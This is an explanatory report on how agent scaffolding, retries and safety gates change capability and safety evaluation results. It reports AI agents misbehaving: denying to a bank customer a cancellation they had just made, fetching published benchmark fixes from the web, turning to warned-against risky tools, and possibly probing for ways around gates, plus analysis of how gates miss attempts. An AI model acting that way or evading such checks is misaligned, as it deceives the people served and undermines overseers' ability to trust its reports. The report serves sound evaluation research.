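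Zheng, Han and colleagues used 350 bug-fixing tasks in eight programming languages. Their 27.4-point gap was on Qwen 3.6-flash, a small model, and the gap on the much larger GLM 5.1 was 12.5 points. Both figures came from single runs, but in a revised version of the paper they averaged three runs of seven scaffoldings and still found a gap of 24.3 points on the small model.

GLM 5.1 scored 19.1% in one version of OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, and 73.4% in another. In the low-scoring version, the model had to write its changes as a patch in its final message, and one wrong line number can make a patch unusable. In the other version, the agent edited the files and code exported the changes. The two versions differed in other ways too, but Zheng, Han and colleagues identify unusable patches as the main problem. Most of the 54-point gap therefore came from having code export the changes,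 a clerical task the model did badly, so the gap is very weak evidence of how well the model fixes bugs.

### Reruns as a yardstick

A score also varies by chance between reruns of the same tasks with the same model and scaffolding. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the pass.

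Liu and Han compared this kind of variation with the effect of changing the scaffolding. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, and repeated at least some of the runs for every model. They split SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest tasks, each of which would take a person more than an hour, and the 445 others they could score. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model passed, with one number per run.

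| Model | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

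No scaffolding was consistently best. The three scaffoldings' average scores across the seven models were within 1.5 points of each other, a difference well within chance. Rerunning typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did changing the scaffolding. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

Four of the models also ran on the larger set, which gives 12 comparisons of two scaffoldings on the same model. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step and mini-swe-agent sends about 800.

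Of the 391 tasks in the larger set that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in all three scaffoldings, it passed 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-swe-agent. Scores this high leave little room for one scaffolding to improve on another, but the scores were also nearly identical on the 45 hard tasks, where there was more room for improvement.

### Exceptions that reverse with the model

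Some combinations of model and scaffolding did differ by more than chance. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points above mini-swe-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a useful way to think about such results. It divides the variation in scores into four parts, which we can write as

score = overall average + model effect + scaffolding effect + pairing effect + rerun variation.

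The pairing effect is how much better or worse a model does in a particular scaffolding than the separate effects of the model and the scaffolding would predict. On Liu and Han's larger set, mini-swe-agent beat OpenCode by 9.2 points with Qwen3.8-27B but lost to it by 1.8 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its average advantage of 3.7 points doesn't describe the result for either model, so no fixed share of a score belongs to the scaffolding.

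OpenCode probably did poorly with Qwen3.8-27B because its code didn't prompt the model to continue when a reply was cut off at the length limit. Claude Code also limits the length of a single reply, but it did prompt the model to continue. In 34 of OpenCode's runs, a cut-off reply was the last step, and 33 of those runs failed.

Liu and Han tested this explanation by adding Claude Code's prompt to OpenCode and rerunning 41 of the failed tasks. The agent passed 63.4% of the attempts with the prompt and 58.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Unmodified OpenCode did so well on tasks it had previously failed because most of its replies weren't cut off the second time. A longer limit also helped, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

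### How many tasks does a comparison need?

When two scaffoldings attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree can tell them apart. Suppose that b tasks pass only with the first scaffolding and c pass only with the second, out of n tasks. The difference in score is

(b − c) / n.

If the scaffoldings are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as b to c. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if this probability is below 0.05.

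Two runs on the same 45 tasks typically have different outcomes on about six. If the same scaffolding succeeds on all six, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03, which is just significant. If the split is five to one, the p-value rises to 0.22. With six differing outcomes, the result is therefore significant only if one scaffolding succeeds on all six, a gap of 13 percentage points.

The number of disagreements also varies from run to run. Taking this into account, Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true gap of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, two runs disagree on about 62. If those split 40 to 22, the gap is 4 points, which is enough for significance. A true gap of about 5 points would produce a significant result four times in five.

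This calculation makes some published differences look less certain. Gertler and colleagues cite a sixfold difference on a mobile-programming benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. With 50 tasks, the model solved one in OpenCode and six in Cursor. Even if the six include the one solved in OpenCode, that leaves five tasks solved only in Cursor and none solved only in OpenCode. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance with probability 0.06.

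A difference between scaffoldings can also be significant in one run but not over two. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffoldings scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode led mini-swe-agent by a significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

An agent's overall score can barely change between runs even when its results on individual tasks do. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one unchanged agent five times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but an evaluator still needs enough tasks to represent the work being evaluated.

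### Differences in cost

The choice of scaffolding can affect cost much more than the score. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffolding cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest. Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task and OpenCode cost 1.36 yuan, but there was no detectable difference in how many tasks they solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the average cost per task ranged only from $0.39 to $0.42 across scaffoldings.

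The number of tokens an agent uses depends on how much fixed text the scaffolding sends at every step, how much of the conversation it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Of the three scaffoldings, mini-swe-agent has the least fixed text, but it used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and each step resends the growing conversation.

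*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that scaffolds differed far more in token use than in success rate. Vats and Golev ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks, once each. With the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and the confidence intervals for the differences all included or touched zero. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

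That ratio is probably too high. Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks, averaged 18 turns, and reported 28,142 tokens per solved task. That is about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly few for an agent that resends its conversation each time. Vats and Golev mention differences in how the programs count tokens as one likely cause of the gap. Providers also charge less for repeated text, so 40 times the tokens wouldn't mean 40 times the cost.

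### Thirty-five releases with one model

If scaffolding strongly affects the score, years of engineering on it should raise the score. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, all using the same model. Each release ran twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The success rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. Token use rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. The later releases sent longer instructions and took more turns. One update increased token use by 52% without changing the success rate. It passed all of the project's automated tests because none of them measured the agent's performance or token use.

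Individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%, but much of that range is probably noise. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in each release's average. With that much noise, the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues stopped every run after ten minutes, which may have penalised releases that did more checking. The study also covers less than a year of one product with one older model.

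Liu and Han found something similar with a stronger model. Claude Opus 5 passed 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks when run in a current release of Claude Code, and 34 when run in a release from a year earlier. The older release cost less than half as much per task.

### What evaluators find when they switch

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It normally uses two general-purpose scaffoldings, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions at each step, other copies rate them, and the agent takes only the best-rated action.

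METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether these two commercial products would do better than the ReAct and Triframe scaffoldings. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

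These products may have been at a disadvantage because they are built to work with a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes stopped and offered to do more if the user wanted, although no one was there to answer. METR also acknowledges that its connections to both products were rough.

Researchers at Princeton had the opposite experience. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard includes CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce the results of published research from its code. Their pages on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* give these results:

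| Model | Scaffolding | Score | Cost of the run |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | HAL Generalist Agent | 33.3% | $127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 |

Opus 4.5 solved 35 of the benchmark's 45 tasks in Claude Code and 19 in CORE-Agent. Rerun variation can't plausibly explain a 16-task difference. The Claude Code entry came from Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on ImpossibleBench. After also correcting some grading errors by hand, the Princeton team declared the benchmark solved, according to its *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

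CORE-Agent was a serious baseline, built specifically for this benchmark. Gertler and colleagues note that GPT-4o had solved 21.5% of the tasks with it and only 6.7% with a general-purpose program. Scaffolding that helped an older model was apparently a poor fit for a newer one. The table also shows that leaderboard rankings can be misleading, because Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent ties with the older Opus 4.1 in Claude Code.

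### Why small and large differences can both be real

The studies compared different kinds of scaffolding. Liu and Han chose three mature coding programs, while Zheng, Han and colleagues mostly adapted general assistants to a coding benchmark. Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with repeated runs. Liu and Han could rule out differences of more than 3.2 points on their larger set, but Zheng, Han and colleagues found scores from 71.5% to 81.7%. The gap between the best and worst scores also tends to grow as researchers add scaffoldings, because one poor entry can widen it.

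Weaker models seem to depend more on their scaffolding. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports this as one of the findings of Harness-Bench, and it would explain why the gap in Claw-SWE-Bench was twice as large on the small model. Scaffolding may also matter more when a model works under tight limits. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which the model could handle only a little text at a time, and a package of scaffolding changes raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. The CORE-Bench result shows that strong models can depend on their scaffolding too.

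Faulty connections can produce score gaps of almost any size. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, which fails without network access, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks, but there were so few of these tasks that the difference could be chance. A model fine-tuned in one scaffolding can also fail in another because of a simple incompatibility, as when OpenCode couldn't parse SWE-Lego's tool calls.

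Some scaffolding also supplies a step that the model tends to miss. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *ReCreate* that agents on SWE-bench often committed their changes too early and so submitted an empty patch. Checking the patch before submission raised the pass rate by just over 2%. A gain that small could be chance, but an empty patch always fails, so the check can clearly rescue some runs.

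*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) gives a clearer example, using games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent could already restart a game after losing, but having code handle the restarts closed 34–60% of the gap between its score and that of an agent built for these games. The code gave the model no new information, but it handled restarts more reliably than the agent had. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, which the experiment didn't control for.

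Relying on single runs is a problem mainly when the gap between scores is small. Chance variation between runs can easily produce a 3-point gap where there is no real difference, but it can't account for a 24-point gap over hundreds of tasks.

### How retries raise a score

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It always solves 40 of them, solves each of another 30 half the time, and never solves the remaining 30. With one attempt per task, it solves 55 on average.

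The scaffolding can also include a completion gate that runs tests and allows up to three attempts in all. If the tests catch every wrong solution and each attempt is independent, the model solves a task of the middle kind with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the expected score is 40 + 30 × 0.875 ≈ 66. If the tests catch only 60% of wrong solutions, that probability falls to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3² × 0.5 = 0.695, because the gate accepts some wrong answers and stops.

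| Set-up | Tasks solved | Attempts used |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One attempt | 55 | 100 |
| Up to three, with perfect tests | 66 | 183 |
| Up to three, with tests that catch 60% of wrong solutions | 61 | 141 |

Every row uses the same model. A rival model that solves 60 tasks in one attempt scores higher than this model if neither has the gate, but lower if only this model has it.

The original *SWE-agent* (2024) experiments show how much retries could add to a score. GPT-4 solved 17.9% of tasks per run on average, but 32.7% in at least one of six runs. Scaffolding that ran GPT-4 six times and always recognised a correct solution would have scored 32.7%. If every task had the same 17.9% chance of success, six independent runs would have solved about 69%. The actual figure is much lower because GPT-4 had almost no chance on many of the tasks.

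A gate that runs the repository's own tests is a legitimate part of the agent, since a developer could use it too. But if the gate runs the benchmark's hidden scoring tests, it gives the agent help that it wouldn't have in real work.

### Matching the scaffolding to the question

| Question | Suitable scaffolding | Main risk |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Which of two models is better? | The same for both, with the same gates and limits, then repeated in a second scaffolding | The scaffolding happens to suit one of the models |
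| What is the most that a model can do? | The best that the evaluator can find or build for that model | A better scaffolding exists |
| How will a product perform? | The product's own, with its real gates, limits and permissions | The test leaves out the user or uses unrepresentative tasks |

Even when every model runs in the same scaffolding, that scaffolding may suit one model better than another. A ranking of two models is more convincing if it holds in two quite different scaffoldings, while a ranking that reverses depends on the scaffolding.

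To find the most that a model can do, an evaluator has to put effort into prompts, tools and scaffolding, which is known as elicitation. The resulting score is always a lower bound on the model's capability. Until Carlini's submission, the leaderboard's best score for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench was 42.2%, far below what the model could do. Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same problem, and an underestimate there could do more harm.

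Two scaffolds with the same success rate can fail in different ways, which matters in a product. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenCode and OpenHands both solved half of the tasks with Qwen 3.6 Plus. By the researchers' classification, OpenHands ended with a plausible but wrong solution in six runs and OpenCode in none. OpenCode more often stopped when it was stuck, in 15 runs against three for OpenHands. A developer has to check much more carefully to catch a plausible but wrong solution than to notice that a run stopped.

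### What a report should disclose

Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record of which model ran in which scaffolding, covering each of their eight components. For a capability score, the evidence above suggests the following minimum:

| Information | Why readers need it |
| :- | :- |
| Model version and reasoning settings | Turning off reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-swe-agent but not in the other two scaffoldings. |
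| Scaffolding version and any changed settings | Token use can rise by half from one release to the next. |
| Gates, the tests they run and the attempts allowed | Retries raise the score without improving the model. |
| Limits on time, steps and reply length, and how many runs reached them | A cut-off reply can look like a failure to solve the task. |
| How the scaffolding connects to the benchmark | The connection alone moved one score from 19.1% to 73.4%. |
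| Access to the web and to later versions of the code | The agent may find the published answer. |
| Tasks used to tune the scaffolding | It may do worse on new tasks. |
| The result of every run, with an interval for any difference | Readers can compare the difference with rerun variation. |
| New, repeated and output tokens, with prices | Total tokens are a poor guide to cost. |

Access to published answers can distort results badly. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and those with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix in 312 of 439 runs. Of the runs Liu and Han could score, 96% passed. Agents with Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 runs, so comparing the models would have been unfair even with identical scaffolding. Liu and Han discarded the results and blocked web access.

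Blocking web access doesn't always keep an agent from finding the fixes. Zheng, Han and colleagues found that some repositories still contained later commits, including the fixes. After they removed those commits, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

A single description of the scaffolding may not cover the whole run either, because some agents can edit their own tools and instructions. Gertler and colleagues would also record each change and when it took effect.

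## What does a safety evaluation show when code blocks the failures?

Scaffolding can change a safety score even more directly than a capability score, because some of its code exists to stop the failures that a safety evaluation counts. Suppose an airline's agent tries to cancel a booking when the policy forbids it, and a gate rejects the call. The customer keeps the booking, so the system as a whole has behaved safely. But the model still proposed the cancellation, which would have gone through without the gate.

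An evaluation can therefore count both attempts and completed violations. An attempt is a proposed action that would break a rule if it took effect. It need not be intentional, since the model may have misread the fare. A completed violation is an attempt that took effect.

Evaluators have to decide when a violation counts as having taken effect. When Dhuri's agents worked without a gate, a forbidden request reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs, but the service refused the request in three of those runs. The count of violations is seven or four, depending on whether it includes the refused requests.

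Some misconduct involves no forbidden action. Qi and colleagues point out that a permission control determines whether an action can take effect, while an obligation concerns how the agent should use the actions available to it. A permission check won't stop an agent with permission to file a record from filing a false one.

### What each number leaves out

Let a be the share of tasks in which the model makes a harmful attempt, and m the share of attempts that the gate misses. With one attempt per task, the share of tasks with a completed violation is

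a × m.

If the model attempts a violation on 2% of tasks and the gate misses 5% of attempts, the model completes a violation on 0.1% of tasks (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). If the gate misses half of the attempts the model actually makes, the rate is 1% (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01). Over 10,000 tasks, that is 100 completed violations instead of 10.

Very different models can produce the same number of completed violations:

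| | Tasks with an attempt | Attempts that the gate misses | Violations in 10,000 tasks | Violations without the gate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Model A | 0.2% | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| Model B | 2% | 5% | 10 | 200 |
| Model C | 10% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 |

Reporting only completed violations would make the three models look equally safe, although removing the gate would add 990 violations for model C and only 10 for model A. A report that gave only attempts wouldn't show how much harm occurred, since model B's 2% attempt rate could mean 200 harmed customers or none, depending on the gate.

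In the airline study, the gates rejected at least one call in 83 of the 250 runs with GPT-4o-mini. To score a run, the benchmark replays the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the database that has no gates. The replay would have carried out the rejected calls, so Reddy and colleagues deleted them from the record first. This was the right way to score the final database, but it means that the success rate does not reflect the rejected attempts.

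A gate's log isn't a reliable count of attempts either, because it contains only the ones the gate caught. If the true rate is 2% and the gate misses half, the log shows 1%. The more attempts the gate misses, the more its log understates the problem. The log can also overstate the problem by including false blocks. *The Harness Is the Model* simulated a bank in which one scaffolding had a reviewer, a second copy of the model that could block the agent's actions and messages. The reviewer blocked an action in 14.1% of conversations but lowered the share with a violation by only 3.2 percentage points, from 9.6% to 6.4%.

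Evaluators need a record of the agent's actions that doesn't depend on the gate or on the agent's own account. In the banking study, 287 conversations contained a violation, and in 26% of them the agent told the customer it had not done what it had just done. Typically, it cancelled a credit agreement after the deadline and then said it couldn't cancel because the deadline had passed. Anyone who checked only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The exact figure is uncertain because the simulated customer's follow-up message assumed that the agent had refused, which may have prompted the denial.

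### Why a gate can do worse than its test results

A gate that missed 5% of harmful attempts in testing can miss half of them in use, because the mix of attempts may differ. Suppose a gate reads each shell command and blocks those that delete customer files. It catches every direct deletion command but misses every deletion made by a script that the command runs. Its designers test it on 95 direct commands and 5 scripts, so it misses 5%. In use, the agent normally works through the project's maintenance scripts, and half of its harmful attempts happen inside one, so the same gate misses 50%.

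In general, if wₖ is the share of attempts that are of kind k, and mₖ is the share of that kind that the gate misses, then

m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ.

The gate's code determines each mₖ, but the model and its work determine each wₖ, so a new model can change the miss rate even if the gate's code stays the same.

Designers often write their own test cases because agents rarely attempt forbidden commands. To be 95% confident that a gate misses fewer than 5% of attempts, they need to see it stop 59 in a row. If the agent makes an attempt in 2% of tasks, collecting 59 takes about 2,950 tasks. Designers can invent 59 forbidden commands in an afternoon, but these may look nothing like the ones the agent would try.

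A better source of test cases is the agent itself. An evaluator can run it in a sandbox without the gate, record its harmful attempts, and replay them to the gate. The recording will contain roughly the right mix of attempts, but it will leave out anything the agent would do only after being blocked, such as trying again. If the agent tries three times and the gate independently misses 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Some agents may also look for a way around the gate, and a test made up of honest mistakes won't measure how well the gate handles that.

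Blocking can also change what the agent attempts. Qi and colleagues gave models a normal tool and a risky one that the instructions warned against. In 18 of 21 model-task combinations, models used the risky tool more often when the normal one failed permanently than when it failed temporarily. A gate that wrongly blocks the normal route could have a similar effect.

A second gate helps only if it catches attempts that the first one misses. If the model attempts a violation in 2% of tasks and one gate misses 5% of those attempts, one task in 1,000 ends in a completed violation. Adding a second gate with the same miss rate lowers that to one in 20,000 (0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05) if the gates miss attempts independently, but leaves it at one in 1,000 if both miss the same attempts.

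The bank's reviewer raised the share of cases about unauthorised payments that the agent handled correctly from 68.8% to 87.5%. In cases about withdrawing from a credit agreement, where the agent often miscounted the days, the share was 66.7% with or without the reviewer. The reviewer was the same model as the agent and probably made the same mistake about the dates. Code that counts the days would be a much better second layer for that rule.

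### Do a model's answers predict what an agent does?

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do, or which option is right, without having it act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model will behave. The inference depends on what they call scaffold-generalization, the assumption that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour once scaffolding surrounds it.

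They give four reasons to doubt this:

- The inputs differ. A questionnaire might tell the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to piece the situation together from an email that arrives among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
- The outputs differ. The questionnaire offers a few options, while an agent builds its own course of action from many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
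- An agent acts repeatedly and responds to what happens, so problems can develop that no single answer would reveal.
- Scaffolding changes how the model works through a problem, for instance by prompting it to plan or by giving it a memory.

In some studies, models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried out the same requests when acting as agents. In another study, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not in agent tasks.

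Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary. Much of it shows that agents are more capable than models on their own, or that small changes in wording alter a model's answers. These findings give reason to doubt that a model's answers predict its behavior, but they don't measure how badly the predictions fail. A direct test would compare many models' answers with their behavior.

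In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide data for a rough version of that test. They gave 13 models 716 ordinary requests in software projects that contained a hidden danger. For example, some files held malicious instructions, and some projects had notes warning that a routine operation would be unsafe there. The researchers judged each run mainly by the commands the agent executed and the changes it made. They also ran the models on HarmBench, which asks for openly harmful text and checks whether the model complies.

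Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 0.6% of the HarmBench requests and GPT-5.4 with none. In the software projects, they did something harmful in 54.7% and 63.9% of runs respectively, excluding runs where the agent was unable to do the task. A low rate on one test therefore doesn't imply a low rate on the other. The models' ranking may carry over to some extent, since the rank correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.49, but with only 13 models that could be chance.

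This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaffolding, because the two benchmarks also test for different dangers. A model can reliably refuse to explain how to make a weapon and still overlook a warning in a README file.

### One model in several scaffoldings

A cleaner experiment keeps the model and tasks the same and changes only the scaffolding. In the largest such experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinion to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered both directly and within three different scaffolds.

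A plain tool loop and a version with a critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras set in advance for "no real difference". The third scaffolding, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers. It lowered the share by 7.3 points. The separate calls usually left out the multiple-choice options, and Gringras also found that asking the same question with or without options could change a score by 5 to 20 points, so some of the drop may come from the test format.

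The average also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

These benchmarks consist of questions, and the only tools in the loop were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. The small effect of the tool loop is therefore weak evidence about agents that can delete files or move money.

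Hu and colleagues tested agents that could take actions. They reran all 13 models on 100 of their tasks in three scaffoldings: their own simple loop, the LangGraph framework and the coding agent Pi. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| Average over 13 models | Simple loop | LangGraph | Pi |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Harmful runs, leaving out incapable ones | 70.5% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
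| Incapable runs | 11.3% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| Safe runs | 26.2% | 25.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful runs, as a share of all runs | 62.5% | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The scaffolding made little difference on the researchers' main measure, shown in the first row, but harmful runs fell by about ten percentage points as a share of all runs. The share of safe runs hardly changed, while the share in which the agent failed harmlessly or refused unnecessarily roughly doubled, so the fall in harm doesn't show that the agents became more careful.

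Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, found larger differences. They tested agents on 210 office, finance, medical and other tasks. Rules set which tools and records each agent could use and what it could share. The table compares a common scaffolding, OpenClaw, with each vendor's own. A compliance score of 1 means no violations.

| Model and vendor's scaffolding | Compliance in OpenClaw | Compliance in the vendor's | Task completion in OpenClaw | Task completion in the vendor's |
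| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 complied best with the rules in OpenClaw but worst when each model ran in its own vendor's scaffolding. All three completed more of their tasks in the vendor's scaffolding, but GPT-5.4 also took many more actions there, which gave it more chances to break a rule.

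The banking study supports the same conclusion. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer, the best result of four models. When it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them all in its prompt, it handled 82.1% correctly, the worst of the four. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% in all five scaffoldings. The test for whether the effect of scaffolding differed between models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the exact rankings are uncertain.

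These experiments suggest that swapping one ordinary loop for another often has little effect on the average safety result. Larger changes appear when the scaffolding alters what the model sees, how much it does or what a reviewer can stop. A small average change can also hide a large one for a single model, so developers can't assume that a safety result will still hold when they change the scaffolding.

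### Weak scaffolding can hide a dangerous capability

An agent may avoid causing harm only because it can't complete the task. In Hu and colleagues' main test, the older DeepSeek-V3 caused harm in about 54% of all its runs, compared with about 69% for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Part of this difference arose because the older model was more often incapable of completing the task (26.1% of runs, compared with 13.8%).

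Better scaffolding can remove that protection without any change to the model. On the harmless CORE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% with one scaffolding and 77.8% with another. Suppose the tasks had measured help with a cyberattack, and the developer had planned to add stronger safeguards at a score of 60%. If it had tested the model only with the weaker scaffolding, it would have released the model without those safeguards.

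Safety evaluators need good elicitation, which helps them avoid underestimating what models can do, as the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains. Safeguards need to be off for this kind of test, because if a filter blocks the dangerous questions, a low score measures the filter and reveals little about the model's knowledge.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses the same concern. The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's Appendix 3.2, which requires companies that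 sign to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The elicitation must minimise both underestimates of the model's capabilities and deception by the model during the test. It must also match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the company expects people to use it. The listed methods include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and extra computing time.

A safety evaluation may need different scaffolding to represent misuse than to represent expected use. A skilled attacker would build good tools and leave out the gates, while an airline's customers will use the agent with its gates in place, so a single test can't represent both situations.

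### Should evaluators test the model or the system?

*The Harness Is the Model* argues that a bank should validate the model and its scaffolding as a pair, because the pair is what it deploys. Liu and colleagues also treat the scaffolding as the thing to evaluate. The arithmetic supports them where the operator controls the whole system. If a model attempts harmful actions in 2% of tasks and a gate misses 5% of those attempts, the system completes a violation in 0.1% of tasks. A model that makes attempts in only 0.5% of tasks, with no gate, completes a violation in all of those tasks, so an operator who compared only the models would choose the system with five times as many violations.

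The argument for testing the model is that other people can change the scaffolding. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that when a company offers its model through an API, developers can put the model in any number of scaffoldings, most of which the company doesn't control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without gates. A good result for one protected system doesn't show that the model is safe in these other uses.

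Testing the model "alone" can mean removing only its safeguards or removing all of its scaffolding. A test with no scaffolding is a poor guide to what happens when a user switches off the safeguards, because that user will keep the tools. The evaluator should remove the safeguards and give the model the best tools available.

The code of practice takes a middle position. Its safety chapter applies to providers of models, not of systems, but says their risk assessments should consider the system's architecture, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable.

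The right test depends on the decision:

| Result | Decision it can support | What it leaves open |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Attempts, with realistic tools and no gate | Which model to use and which gates to build | How much harm the finished product will do |
| Share of recorded attempts that a gate misses | Whether the gate is good enough | Kinds of attempt that nobody recorded |
| Completed violations in the whole system | Whether to launch this version for this use | Safety in any other scaffolding |
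| Best capability score, with safeguards off | Whether to release the model and how strongly to protect it | How often it would cause harm in ordinary use |
| Answers to questions about conduct | Which models to examine more closely | How an agent will behave |

An airline choosing an agent for its own website mainly needs the first three results. A company about to publish a model's weights needs the first and the fourth, because it can't rely on anyone else to keep the code that blocks failures.

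### When to test again

A result applies to the configuration that produced it, but some changes don't require repeating the whole evaluation. If a developer edits only a gate, they can replay recorded attempts and permitted actions through it to see most of the effect, then run a short live trial to check how the agent responds to the new blocks. A new model can make different attempts, so the developer needs to measure the attempts again and then test the gate on them.

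Changes elsewhere in the system can matter as much:

| Change | Evidence that it can affect safety |
| :- | :- |
| The agent searches for the rules instead of having them in its prompt | In the bank, 17.1% of conversations contained a violation when the search missed the relevant rule, compared with 10.3% when it found one. |
| The agent gains a long memory | Adding 80 harmless entries of customer history raised violations in the bank from 9.6% to 11.1%. |
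| Several agents replace one | In Liu and colleagues' tests, the compliance score for tool use was 0.91 with one agent and 0.64 with several. |
| The normal way of doing a task stops working | In most of Qi and colleagues' comparisons, models used the risky tool more often. |
| The agent gets new tools or access to new data | It can make kinds of attempt that the gate has never met. |

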